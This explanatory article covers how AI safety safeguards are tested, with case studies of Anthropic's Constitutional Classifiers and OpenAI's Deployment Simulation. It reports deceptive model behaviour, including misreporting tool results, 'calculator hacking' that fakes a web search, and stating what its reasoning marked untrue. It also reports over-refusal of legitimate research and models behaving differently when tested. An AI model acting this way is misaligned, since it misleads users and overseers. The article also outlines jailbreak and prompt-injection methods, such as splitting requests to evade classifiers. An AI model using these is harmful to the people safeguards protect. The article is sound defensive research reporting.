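# Pilot trials, simulation and small-scale tests of new AI safety measures

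## What a simulation, a small test and a staged pilot can each show

A safety measure, or safeguard, is anything people add to an AI system or its surroundings to prevent harm. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, and limit who may use the most capable versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes known weaknesses in these methods and reports that developers usually layer several of them.

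Most of these measures are only a few years old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a broad research survey, describes the evidence on how well AI risk management works in the real world as limited. Developers of a new safeguard therefore have to decide how much to test it before people depend on it. Trying it on real users gives the most realistic evidence, but it exposes them, and sometimes everyone else, to any failures. Simulations and small-scale tests avoid that exposure but don't fully reproduce real use. Nuclear engineers argued over the same choice from the 1960s on, and so did missile defence planners, who often built and fielded a system while still testing it (a practice called concurrency).

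A convenient example is a filter for dangerous requests, a small program that scores how dangerous each request looks before the model answers and blocks those that score above a threshold. It can let a dangerous request through (a miss) or stop a harmless one (a false alarm), and moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes filters of this kind that Google DeepMind developed to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. When setting the threshold, the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are so rare that nearly everyone stopped by a stricter filter would be innocent.

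### Three ways to test the filter

A simulation is a model of real use in which the filter runs without affecting the world. The developer might replay stored conversations through it, or have a second AI model play the users, and count the errors. A small-scale evaluation uses fewer cases, a smaller system or one part of the whole, and the tester extrapolates from the results. For example, the developer might test the filter on 500 dangerous requests that experts wrote, with no chatbot behind it. In a staged pilot, a limited group of real users works with the filter switched on, under monitoring, and the developer sets conditions in advance for widening, pausing or stopping the pilot. Shadow deployment, in which the filter runs on live traffic and records its decisions without acting on them, lies between simulation and pilot. Red-teaming, where people or programs try to make the safeguard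 fail, can be combined with any of these methods.

A simulation can cover a very large volume of traffic, and it estimates error rates well for the kind of traffic it reproduces. An engineer can run a small evaluation, fix the filter and repeat the evaluation the same day, which makes it the natural way to find out whether the mechanism works at all. Only real use shows how people and their software respond to the filter. Honest users reword their requests or give up, a customer's software breaks when a request is refused, and attackers return with new methods.

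These tests mean little unless the developer has first said what the filter is for. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* puts this first, recommending that a developer turn a usage policy into a requirement ("safeguards must prevent" a given act) and state which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes. The institute also asks for regular retesting after release, since new ways around a safeguard keep appearing.

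### The parts of a staged pilot

In a staged pilot, the developer must decide whom to admit, what to monitor, what would stop the trial and what would allow it to expand. For the filter, the developer might admit a thousand business customers whose identity it has checked, then monitor the share of requests blocked, the complaints, and a sample of the requests that got through. One confirmed answer to a weapons question could stop the trial, and six weeks without a stop, followed by a review, could open it to the next group. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical order of admission that starts with a small group of outside users or research partners under strict monitoring agreements, followed by verified commercial customers, then academics with credentials, and finally the public. Its description gives no numerical threshold for halting.

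Medical trials have had more exact rules for stopping. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938* reports a randomized trial in which 30 healthy adults took a probiotic for 56 days each, a total of 1,680 days of observation. Healthy people get a fever about once in 160 days, so the investigators could expect ten or eleven fevers even if the probiotic did nothing. The trial would halt for review at 29 fevers or three cases of sepsis. The investigators also reported to a safety board after every ten participants, with separate cut-offs for each batch. But a trial this small can miss a real increase in harm. If the probiotic had doubled the fever rate, the expected count would have been 21, and the trial would probably have run to its end.

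Drug trials are the familiar model for this sequence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives typical figures in a guide for patients, *Step 3: Clinical Research*. Phase 1 involves 20 to 100 people and lasts several months. It is used to find a tolerable dose and identify acute side effects, and about 70% of drugs move on to Phase 2. Phase 2 involves up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years, and about a third of drugs pass it. Phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 patients and lasts one to four years. It supplies most of the safety data because the earlier groups are too small to reveal the less common side effects. Phase 4 follows several thousand patients after approval. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold" before or during a trial, for example when volunteers face an unreasonable risk or the application has too little information about the risks.

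### How a substitute for real use can mislead

Simulations and small evaluations go wrong mainly when the test cases differ from real ones, failures are too rare to show up, attackers adapt, or the fault lies in how the parts of the system work together.

Google DeepMind's filters are an unusually clear example of how unrepresentative tests can mislead. The filters are probes, small classifiers that read the language model's internal activity instead of the text. Kramár and colleagues trained a standard type, an attention probe, on short prompts, and it missed about 10% of new short attacks. When they placed harmful requests inside very long prompts full of ordinary computer code, the same probe missed 88%. A simpler probe, which averages its score over the entire prompt, went from missing 14% to missing 99%, because one harmful sentence barely changes an average over several hundred thousand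 words. Training on long prompts reduced the attention probe's misses to about 1%, at 22 times the training cost. A redesigned probe, which looks for the highest score in any short stretch of text, missed 3% after training only on short prompts. Adding more short prompts to the original test would not have exposed the problem, because it would only have measured the miss rate on short prompts more precisely.

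Recorded traffic is a better source of test cases than invented prompts, but it goes out of date. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) lists new applications, new tools, world events and the season among the reasons last month's conversations can be a poor guide to next month's. The model's own behaviour can also distort the results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

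Published defences can look much weaker once attackers adapt to them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares seven existing defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent reading it acts against its user. Several of the defences let few attacks through when the attacks came from a fixed list. When the attacking program could see the results and revise its text, the share of attacks that got through those same defences rose as high as 50%. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a similar jump for filters against harmful requests, where a guard that had almost stopped a fixed attack failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. Both papers propose their own defence, so the researchers had some reason to make the older ones look weak.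 But Kramár and colleagues concede that their own techniques also do little to reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The last kind of error comes from judging a whole system by tests of its parts. The Frontier Model Forum notes in its advice on testing that safeguards that work correctly alone can have weaknesses in combination. Suppose the filter judges each message by itself while the chatbot remembers the entire conversation. A user can then split a dangerous request into harmless pieces and let the chatbot combine them. Testing either component alone would not reveal the problem, because both work as designed. A combination can also outperform its parts. When the DeepMind team let the probe decide the clear cases and sent the doubtful ones, about 8% of requests, to a full language model, the pair made fewer errors than either did alone.

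### Measuring with and without the other protections

Safeguards come in layers, so a test result for the filter depends on which other safeguards were switched on. Suppose the chatbot is trained to refuse dangerous requests but still answers 5 in 100, and the filter misses 10 in 100. If these failures are independent, 0.5 in 100 get past both. But if the disguises that fool the filter also fool the chatbot, up to 5 in 100 could get through, the same number as with no filter.

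In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) consider ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincided. They compared seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that might cause such methods to fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions apply to several methods at once. Their analysis was theoretical and measured no failure rates, but it is enough to make multiplying the failure rates of untested layers look reckless.

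A test of the complete system measures how well it protects the public today, but not how much each layer contributes. The developer therefore cannot use the result to predict what will happen if one layer changes, for example if the next version of the chatbot refuses less often. To predict that, the developer needs the filter's miss rate and the chatbot's refusal rate, each measured separately, and the rate for both together on the same requests.

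It also needs an estimate of what the model could do without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) shows why, using four models from 2024. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, so they looked about equally safe. But on a test of the relevant chemistry knowledge, o1 scored at least 70% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 45%, so anyone who got past the refusals would have gained a good deal more from o1. The knowledge scores are rough because the researchers had no access to unprotected versions and had to use questions mild enough to avoid triggering the safeguards.

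### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even if the filter stops every dangerous request in a test, it could still miss some later. After n trials with no failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. The statistician Hanley published this rule in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a serious complication.

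The derivation takes two lines. If the filter misses a share p of dangerous requests, the chance that it catches n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench to the bedside* recommends for small trials. At 100 trials it gives 2.95%, close to the rule's 3%. The last column of the table assumes a service that receives 10,000 dangerous requests a day.

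| Trials without a failure | Highest miss rate compatible with the result | Misses per day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003%, or 1 in about 333,000 | 0.03, or about one a month |

The bound is a worst case, and the true rate may be far lower. Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects not seen in trials, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make such effects look more common than they are. Still, the bound is often high enough to be a concern. Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations, none of which had reported a major injury to a blood vessel with loss of life or limb, and the upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%.

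The same calculation shows how large a simulation has to be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* points out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is just under 10%. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30 million conversations without a failure. These figures assume that the conversations are independent, and a million rewordings of the same fifty requests are much closer to fifty independent trials than to a million.

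Testers can partly avoid the need for such large samples by measuring how likely each request is to get a harmful answer, instead of recording only a pass or fail. A language model's answers vary between attempts, so a request it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured this probability, p, for each request, which let them use near misses that a pass-or-fail test discards. They converted p into a score, −log(−log p), and found that the highest scores grow roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to forecast the risk in larger deployments. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true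 value. However, the largest deployment they checked was about a thousand times the size of the test, while real services handle billions of requests a day. They also assumed that requests in deployment resemble those in the test, so their forecasts don't account for attackers who learn.

The 3/n rule also fails under that assumption. It works if the test cases and the real cases are drawn at random from the same population, but an attacker chooses requests deliberately. Suppose the filter misses one particular disguise, which appears in one in a million dangerous requests. A test of 3,000 requests will almost certainly not include it, and the bound of 1 in 1,000 will be correct for ordinary traffic. If somebody then finds the disguise, uses it every time and posts it online, the filter will miss all of that person's requests and those of anyone who copies the method.

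Against such an opponent, it is more useful to measure how much work it takes to find the first weakness, and the Frontier Model Forum includes the effort needed to circumvent a safeguard among the data for estimating the remaining risk. But effort is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend on the red team's members, instructions and tools, and on how many rounds it plays. A team may find nothing because the filter is strong or because it ran out of time.

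### Weinberg on questions that science cannot answer

The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had encountered the same arithmetic in the debate over reactor safety. In *Science and trans-science*, Weinberg (1972) called questions of fact "trans-scientific" if they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them. In his main examples, the experiment is easy to describe but impossible to carry out.

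A radiation dose of 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly limit under the standards of the time, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Confirming that increase directly, at 95% confidence, would take about 8 billion mice.

Reactor accidents were another example. Engineers estimated the chance of a catastrophe by drawing up trees of possible component failures and combining the parts' known failure rates. They arrived at figures such as one in 10 million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted these figures because nobody could prove that the trees included every way a reactor could fail, and because the probabilities were too small to check. He wrote that checking them would require running something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years. Under the 3/n rule, even those 10 million reactor-years without an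 accident would give an upper bound three times as high as the estimate.

Weinberg argued that some uncertainty of extrapolation always remains unless engineers build the thing at full size and test it under the exact conditions of use. Makers of jet engines do build full-scale prototypes. Nobody builds a trial copy of the Aswan Dam, and its faults might take a century to appear. An AI filter falls between these cases. A developer can build a full-size copy cheaply, as with the jet engine, but cannot reproduce the conditions of use in advance, because they involve millions of people, some of whom will spend months looking for a way past the filter.

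Weinberg wanted scientists to settle every part of a question that they could, and then say openly where their knowledge stopped. He thought science could answer what would happen if all the safety rods in a certain type of reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, and that the answer was agreed. He did not think science could settle whether all the rods could ever fail together, and he thought the public had as much right to a say on that question as the experts. He also saw that engineers can sometimes make an unanswerable question less important. The dispute over permitted radiation doses mattered much less once reactors could run at a hundredth of the old limit or less.

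The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks found the idea useful but too broad. In a letter to the same journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, he separated questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Nobody knew whether the filter failed on long prompts until somebody tried them, so that question was of the second kind. A larger test will not show how often the filter will fail against a disguise that nobody has invented yet. That question is much closer to Weinberg's example of a reactor accident.

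## Filters against misuse of Claude: red-teaming, then a silent trial on live traffic

Since 2024, Anthropic, which develops Claude, has been testing Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has tried them against paid attackers and machine-generated attacks and in an open contest, and it ran the latest version in shadow deployment for a month.

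Claude's training already makes it refuse most requests of this kind, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of writing a request that get past the refusal. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on the vast majority of dangerous questions in a field. They reasoned that an untrained person would need detailed, correct answers to a long series of questions, and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. Most of the tests below define failure by this standard, which is fairly lenient because a filter can leak several answers and still pass. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges that protection is weaker if a small amount of help would be enough.

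### How the filters work

The developers first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what Claude may and may not discuss. It allows Claude to explain the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model then writes large numbers of requests and answers for each category, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers train two classifiers on this material and on ordinary harmless text. One classifier reads what the user types, while the other reads Claude's answer as it appears, updates its score with every fragment, and cuts the answer off if the score crosses a threshold. To cover a new danger, the developers edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

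### A prototype too strict to use

In 2024 Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws), to invite 405 people to attack a prototype. It gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the prototype to answer them all. A language model graded each answer against a list of details that an unguarded model usually gives, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the unguarded model's. About 183 people took an active part and submitted 113 reports. No report passed on all ten questions. Across all their reports, the most successful participant got six answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

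Anthropic describes this as more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming. Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours by counting the blocks of time in which each participant was active and calibrating the total against self-reported hours. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that it may be too high. Under the 3/n rule, 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak is still compatible with a rate of about one every 1,600 hours, assuming every hour of attack is equally skilled.

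The prototype would also have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a product anyone could sell. The exercise therefore showed only that a filter of this type could hold out against skilled attackers if false alarms didn't matter.

The exercise also revealed a fault that testing the classifiers alone would not have found. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team discovered that the surrounding software kept sending up to 128 tokens of text (perhaps a hundred words) after the classifier had flagged the answer.

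Sharma and colleagues then measured the layers separately on a random tenth of the participants' prompts. The unguarded model gave a passing answer to about 16% of them, and Claude with only its refusal training to about 14%. Adding the classifier on user messages reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The unguarded model's rate was low because many participants had changed their questions so much to get past the filter that even this model no longer gave the forbidden answer.

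### Three figures for a usable version

The team then built a more usable version. It extended the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds, used a smaller model for the classifiers and focused on chemical weapons. The results Anthropic published in early 2025 came from three separate measurements, none of which involved human attackers.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a robustness test using 10,000 machine-generated attack prompts. Of these, 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the filter. Sharma and colleagues had removed prompts that failed even on an unguarded model, so the 86% describes attacks already known to work. They had also held out 5,681 prompts built with techniques missing from the training data, which made the test much harder than a rerun of familiar attacks. However, the list of prompts was fixed, so the test did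 not include an attacker adapting to the filter.

To measure false alarms, the team compared refusals with and without the filter on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. The filter raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. Covering a narrow subject helped keep false alarms low; when the team applied the improved method to the prototype's full range of weapons, the false alarm rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

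The third figure, 23.7% more computation, is an estimate from the cost of processing each piece of text in a sample of real queries.

At this point Anthropic had evidence that people could not break one filter, but that filter was too strict to use. There was also evidence that a different filter was usable, though outside attackers had not yet tried to break it.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to break a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test had eight successive levels, each a question about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people tried, and Anthropic based its main results on the 339 who passed at least the first level. Those 339 held more than 300,000 exchanges with the system over an estimated 3,700 hours.

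Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total. According to its safeguards report, each needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

Those hours are probably the most useful result of the contest, because no automated test had shown how much work a break would take. But the conditions were artificial. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions to know. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept setting it off and retrained the classifiers. Both conditions made the attackers' work easier. However, participants had only a week and could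 win at most $20,000, while somebody who wants a weapon may have months. The answers they got were less detailed than an unguarded model's, but Anthropic suspects this was largely because participants moved on as soon as they passed a level.

### Release with Claude Opus 4

The filters went live in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes this as a precaution, since the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. At first they covered only biological weapons, while the public challenge had been about chemical ones. The released classifiers were also smaller than those in the challenge, and Anthropic had tuned them to raise fewer false alarms. Anthropic acknowledges in its safeguards report that the earlier red-teaming therefore did not guarantee that the released classifiers would be as robust.

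To narrow the gap, Anthropic tested the release candidate itself. It applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions, producing 10,000 examples, and the candidate blocked 99.7% of them. The candidate also blocked 98.3% of a collection of successful attacks from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. That comparison probably favours the newer filter, because the attackers had designed those prompts to beat an earlier one. Before launch, Anthropic also ran a bounty in which the new classifiers guarded an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. This and other red-teaming produced a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company says it found remedies for them.

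Anthropic relied on finding and fixing the remaining failures after release. Slower, more accurate classifiers would search past conversations for breaches, the bounty would continue, and contractors would watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. To test the repair step, the team split about 16,000 old red-teaming prompts by date, had a language model write variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those variations. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although deploying it could take days.

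Anthropic also predicted that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than about one day in every five to ten. Only experience after release could test this. Government testers found weaknesses both before and after deployment, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), and one discovery led the company to restructure the system instead of patching it.

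### The 2026 version

Further red-teaming had exposed a weakness. One classifier checked the request and the other checked the answer, so an attacker could make each look harmless by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that checks the answer together with the request. This was more robust but took 50% more compute to run, so they looked for a more efficient design.

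The final design has two stages. A probe screens every exchange, using almost no extra computation because it reuses what Claude has already computed. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the outcome depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The probe can be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computation, and the user never notices it.

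| Version | Cost relative to the older design | High-risk weaknesses found | Attack queries | Share of live traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk weakness here is an attack that gets passing answers to more than five of eight questions. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, based on usage logs. They found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

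Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest robustness of the four versions, but the counts are too small to be sure. If the final version had been no better than the original, testers should have found three or four weaknesses in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The team also raised the rewards and replaced half of the questions partway through the series. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so whether a bounty finds any depends partly on who takes part.

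The reduction in computation is much easier to establish. The final version needs about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4. The earlier figure of 23.7% was for a different model, so the two are only roughly comparable.

### What a silent filter can measure

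From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the final version in shadow deployment on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

Anthropic describes this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38%. That seems too generous. The older figure was the difference between two refusal rates in a small sample and could have been due to chance. The three earlier versions refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of live traffic, so the new version's rate is within their range and slightly higher than two of theirs.

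The 0.05% figure is reliable, and only a large volume of real traffic could have produced it. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 conversations would contain two or three flags, far too few for a precise estimate. The figure includes any dangerous requests that the filter caught correctly, so the share of traffic flagged by mistake is at most 0.05%. Anthropic measured this without mistakenly refusing any users. But a silent filter doesn't protect anyone either, so a trial like this is safe only while the existing safeguards stay on.

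Real traffic also contains things that testers don't think of. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes a related classifier that the company developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. On hundreds of invented conversations, it caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones and raised no false alarms. When Anthropic ran it on a share of live traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about nuclear weapons, which were in the news because of events in the Middle East. A second program that reviewed several flagged conversations together recognised them as talk about current events.

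Misses are much harder to measure this way than false alarms, which reviewers can find in the log. To count misses, the developer would need another way of knowing which unflagged conversations were dangerous, such as running a slower, stronger classifier over the same traffic or planting attacks. Something similar to planting attacks happened by accident when the nuclear classifier flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers. They didn't know the classifier was running, so they weren't trying to get past it.

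The main limit of shadow deployment as a security test is that it doesn't show how attackers would adapt to the new filter. During that December, flags had no effect that attackers could see, so any attackers in the traffic were adapting to the safeguards already in force. An attack that the new filter would have stopped might come back in another form once the filter began blocking. One advantage for the developer is that attackers learn nothing about the filter before it goes live.

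Honest users can't react to a silent filter either, so its log doesn't show which of them would have reworded a blocked question or cancelled their subscription.

### What only release could answer

Through red-teaming, calculation and a silent trial, Anthropic learned well enough whether the mechanism worked, what it cost, and how often it would interrupt ordinary traffic, so it did not need a pilot for these questions. The silent trial probably measured false alarms better than a pilot with a thousand users would have. The two-stage design has since gone into use. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a probe in Claude Opus 5 that screens every request for cyberattacks and passes anything suspicious to a second check.

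The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates what was left. Its filters covered cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model, and they passed risky requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic evaluated the model internally and red-teamed it both internally and externally before launch. The company expected the filters to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that researchers were complaining of false alarms within hours of the release, including an immunologist who had used standard cancer terminology.

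The forecast could still be right despite the complaints, because an average of 5% can mean no interruptions for most people and constant ones for a cancer researcher. A silent trial could have found that concentration if someone had broken the flags down by type of user, but it could not have shown how much the interruptions would matter to those users. Anthropic had deliberately launched with broad biology filters because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. It then spent several weeks rewriting the rules with expert feedback, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* recounts, and in August it reported about 85% fewer biology interruptions in its tests.

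Users also objected that Fable 5 gave worse answers to requests about building advanced AI systems without telling the user, a problem that no error rate would have captured. Anthropic reversed this within days and, in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, said it had made the wrong tradeoff. The company explained that visible safeguards "can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time, and that it had chosen hidden ones to release the model quickly.

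Releasing a model also tests whether its developer can find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them. Failure may harm people who never agreed to take part in a trial. By late November 2026, Anthropic was less willing to run that test on its strongest systems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the company had postponed the general release of some frontier models until its methods for detecting and preventing misuse met a higher standard.

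## OpenAI's simulated deployments: replaying old conversations with a new model

Anthropic could run its filter silently on live traffic because the filter only read the conversations. A new model writes replies, so a developer can't try it on live users without showing them what it writes. In June 2026 OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, published a method that avoids this problem, called Deployment Simulation. OpenAI removes the last reply from old conversations and has the unreleased model write a new one, which no user sees. It uses these replies to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release.

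### From an old conversation to a forecast

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a five-step procedure. OpenAI's researchers randomly sample user messages from recent traffic and delete everything that follows each one in its conversation. The candidate model then writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. An automated auditor searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Next, the researchers settle the instructions for a grader, another language model that decides whether a reply shows a particular misbehaviour, and count the cases. If the grader flags 20 replies in 200,000, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After release, they run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

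An ordinary safety test can't by itself predict how often a model will produce forbidden content in real use. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden depictions of violence 16.9% of the time on prompts that OpenAI had chosen for their difficulty, but in about 14 replies per 100,000 in real use.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four "Thinking" models in the GPT-5 series, which reason in writing before they answer. All the conversations came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, temporary chats, traffic from other companies' software and anything with a file attached, so the forecasts provide little evidence about those uses.

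The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the rules for scoring them on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which the team finished after the release but before seeing the outcomes. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

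### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5 times across these models. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 7. The largest errors could be roughly ten times greater. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were as follows, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
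|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

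The rate for tool results tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, also tripled. The simulation had predicted a steep fall, which was wrong by a factor of 21 and would have led a developer relying on it to think the problem was nearly solved.

The team also compared its forecasts with a simple guess that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but was no better on average. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. OpenAI emphasises the large changes, which are the ones a developer most wants to know about. But the developer only learns which rates have changed after release. Until then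 it has only a forecast that some rate will rise or fall sharply, and OpenAI concedes that occasional large errors make such a forecast harder to trust.

The simulation predicted changes better than the difficult prompts, which covered nine kinds of forbidden content and which OpenAI already used for launch decisions. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

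That gap probably overstates the simulation's advantage. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4. Three of the difficult prompts' six errors concern extremist content, on which every model scored perfectly, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. The simulation's success on extremism for GPT-5.4 rests on a rise from about one case to about two in 200,000 replies, which could easily be chance. When the team compared predicted rates instead of directions, the simulation was more accurate for six of nine kinds of content. The March forecasts, the only ones OpenAI registered before release, had no clear advantage over either alternative.

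### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because the new model's users write different prompts from the old model's users, which researchers call prompt distribution shift, or because the simulated conditions differ from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own traffic after release. Since these conversations came from GPT-5.4's own users, a large gap between the replayed and real rates suggested that the simulated conditions were the cause. To isolate the effect of the shift, they also compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users' messages with its replies to messages from GPT-5.2's users.

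The largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated conditions and real ones. If the simulation had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from that used to serve real users, which they have since corrected.

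Prompt distribution shift was a smaller problem here, but it occurs even when the model stays the same. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. The researchers had sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, and they now think the most recent weeks might have worked better. They can't be sure, because OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during that time.

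### New and rare misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers know of no other significant new misbehaviour in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their auditor found it in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so the method would have caught it before release. A fixed set of tests would have caught it only if somebody had thought to test for it. The old conversations didn't need to contain examples, because the new model produced them. However, this is a single retrospective success with a fairly common behaviour.

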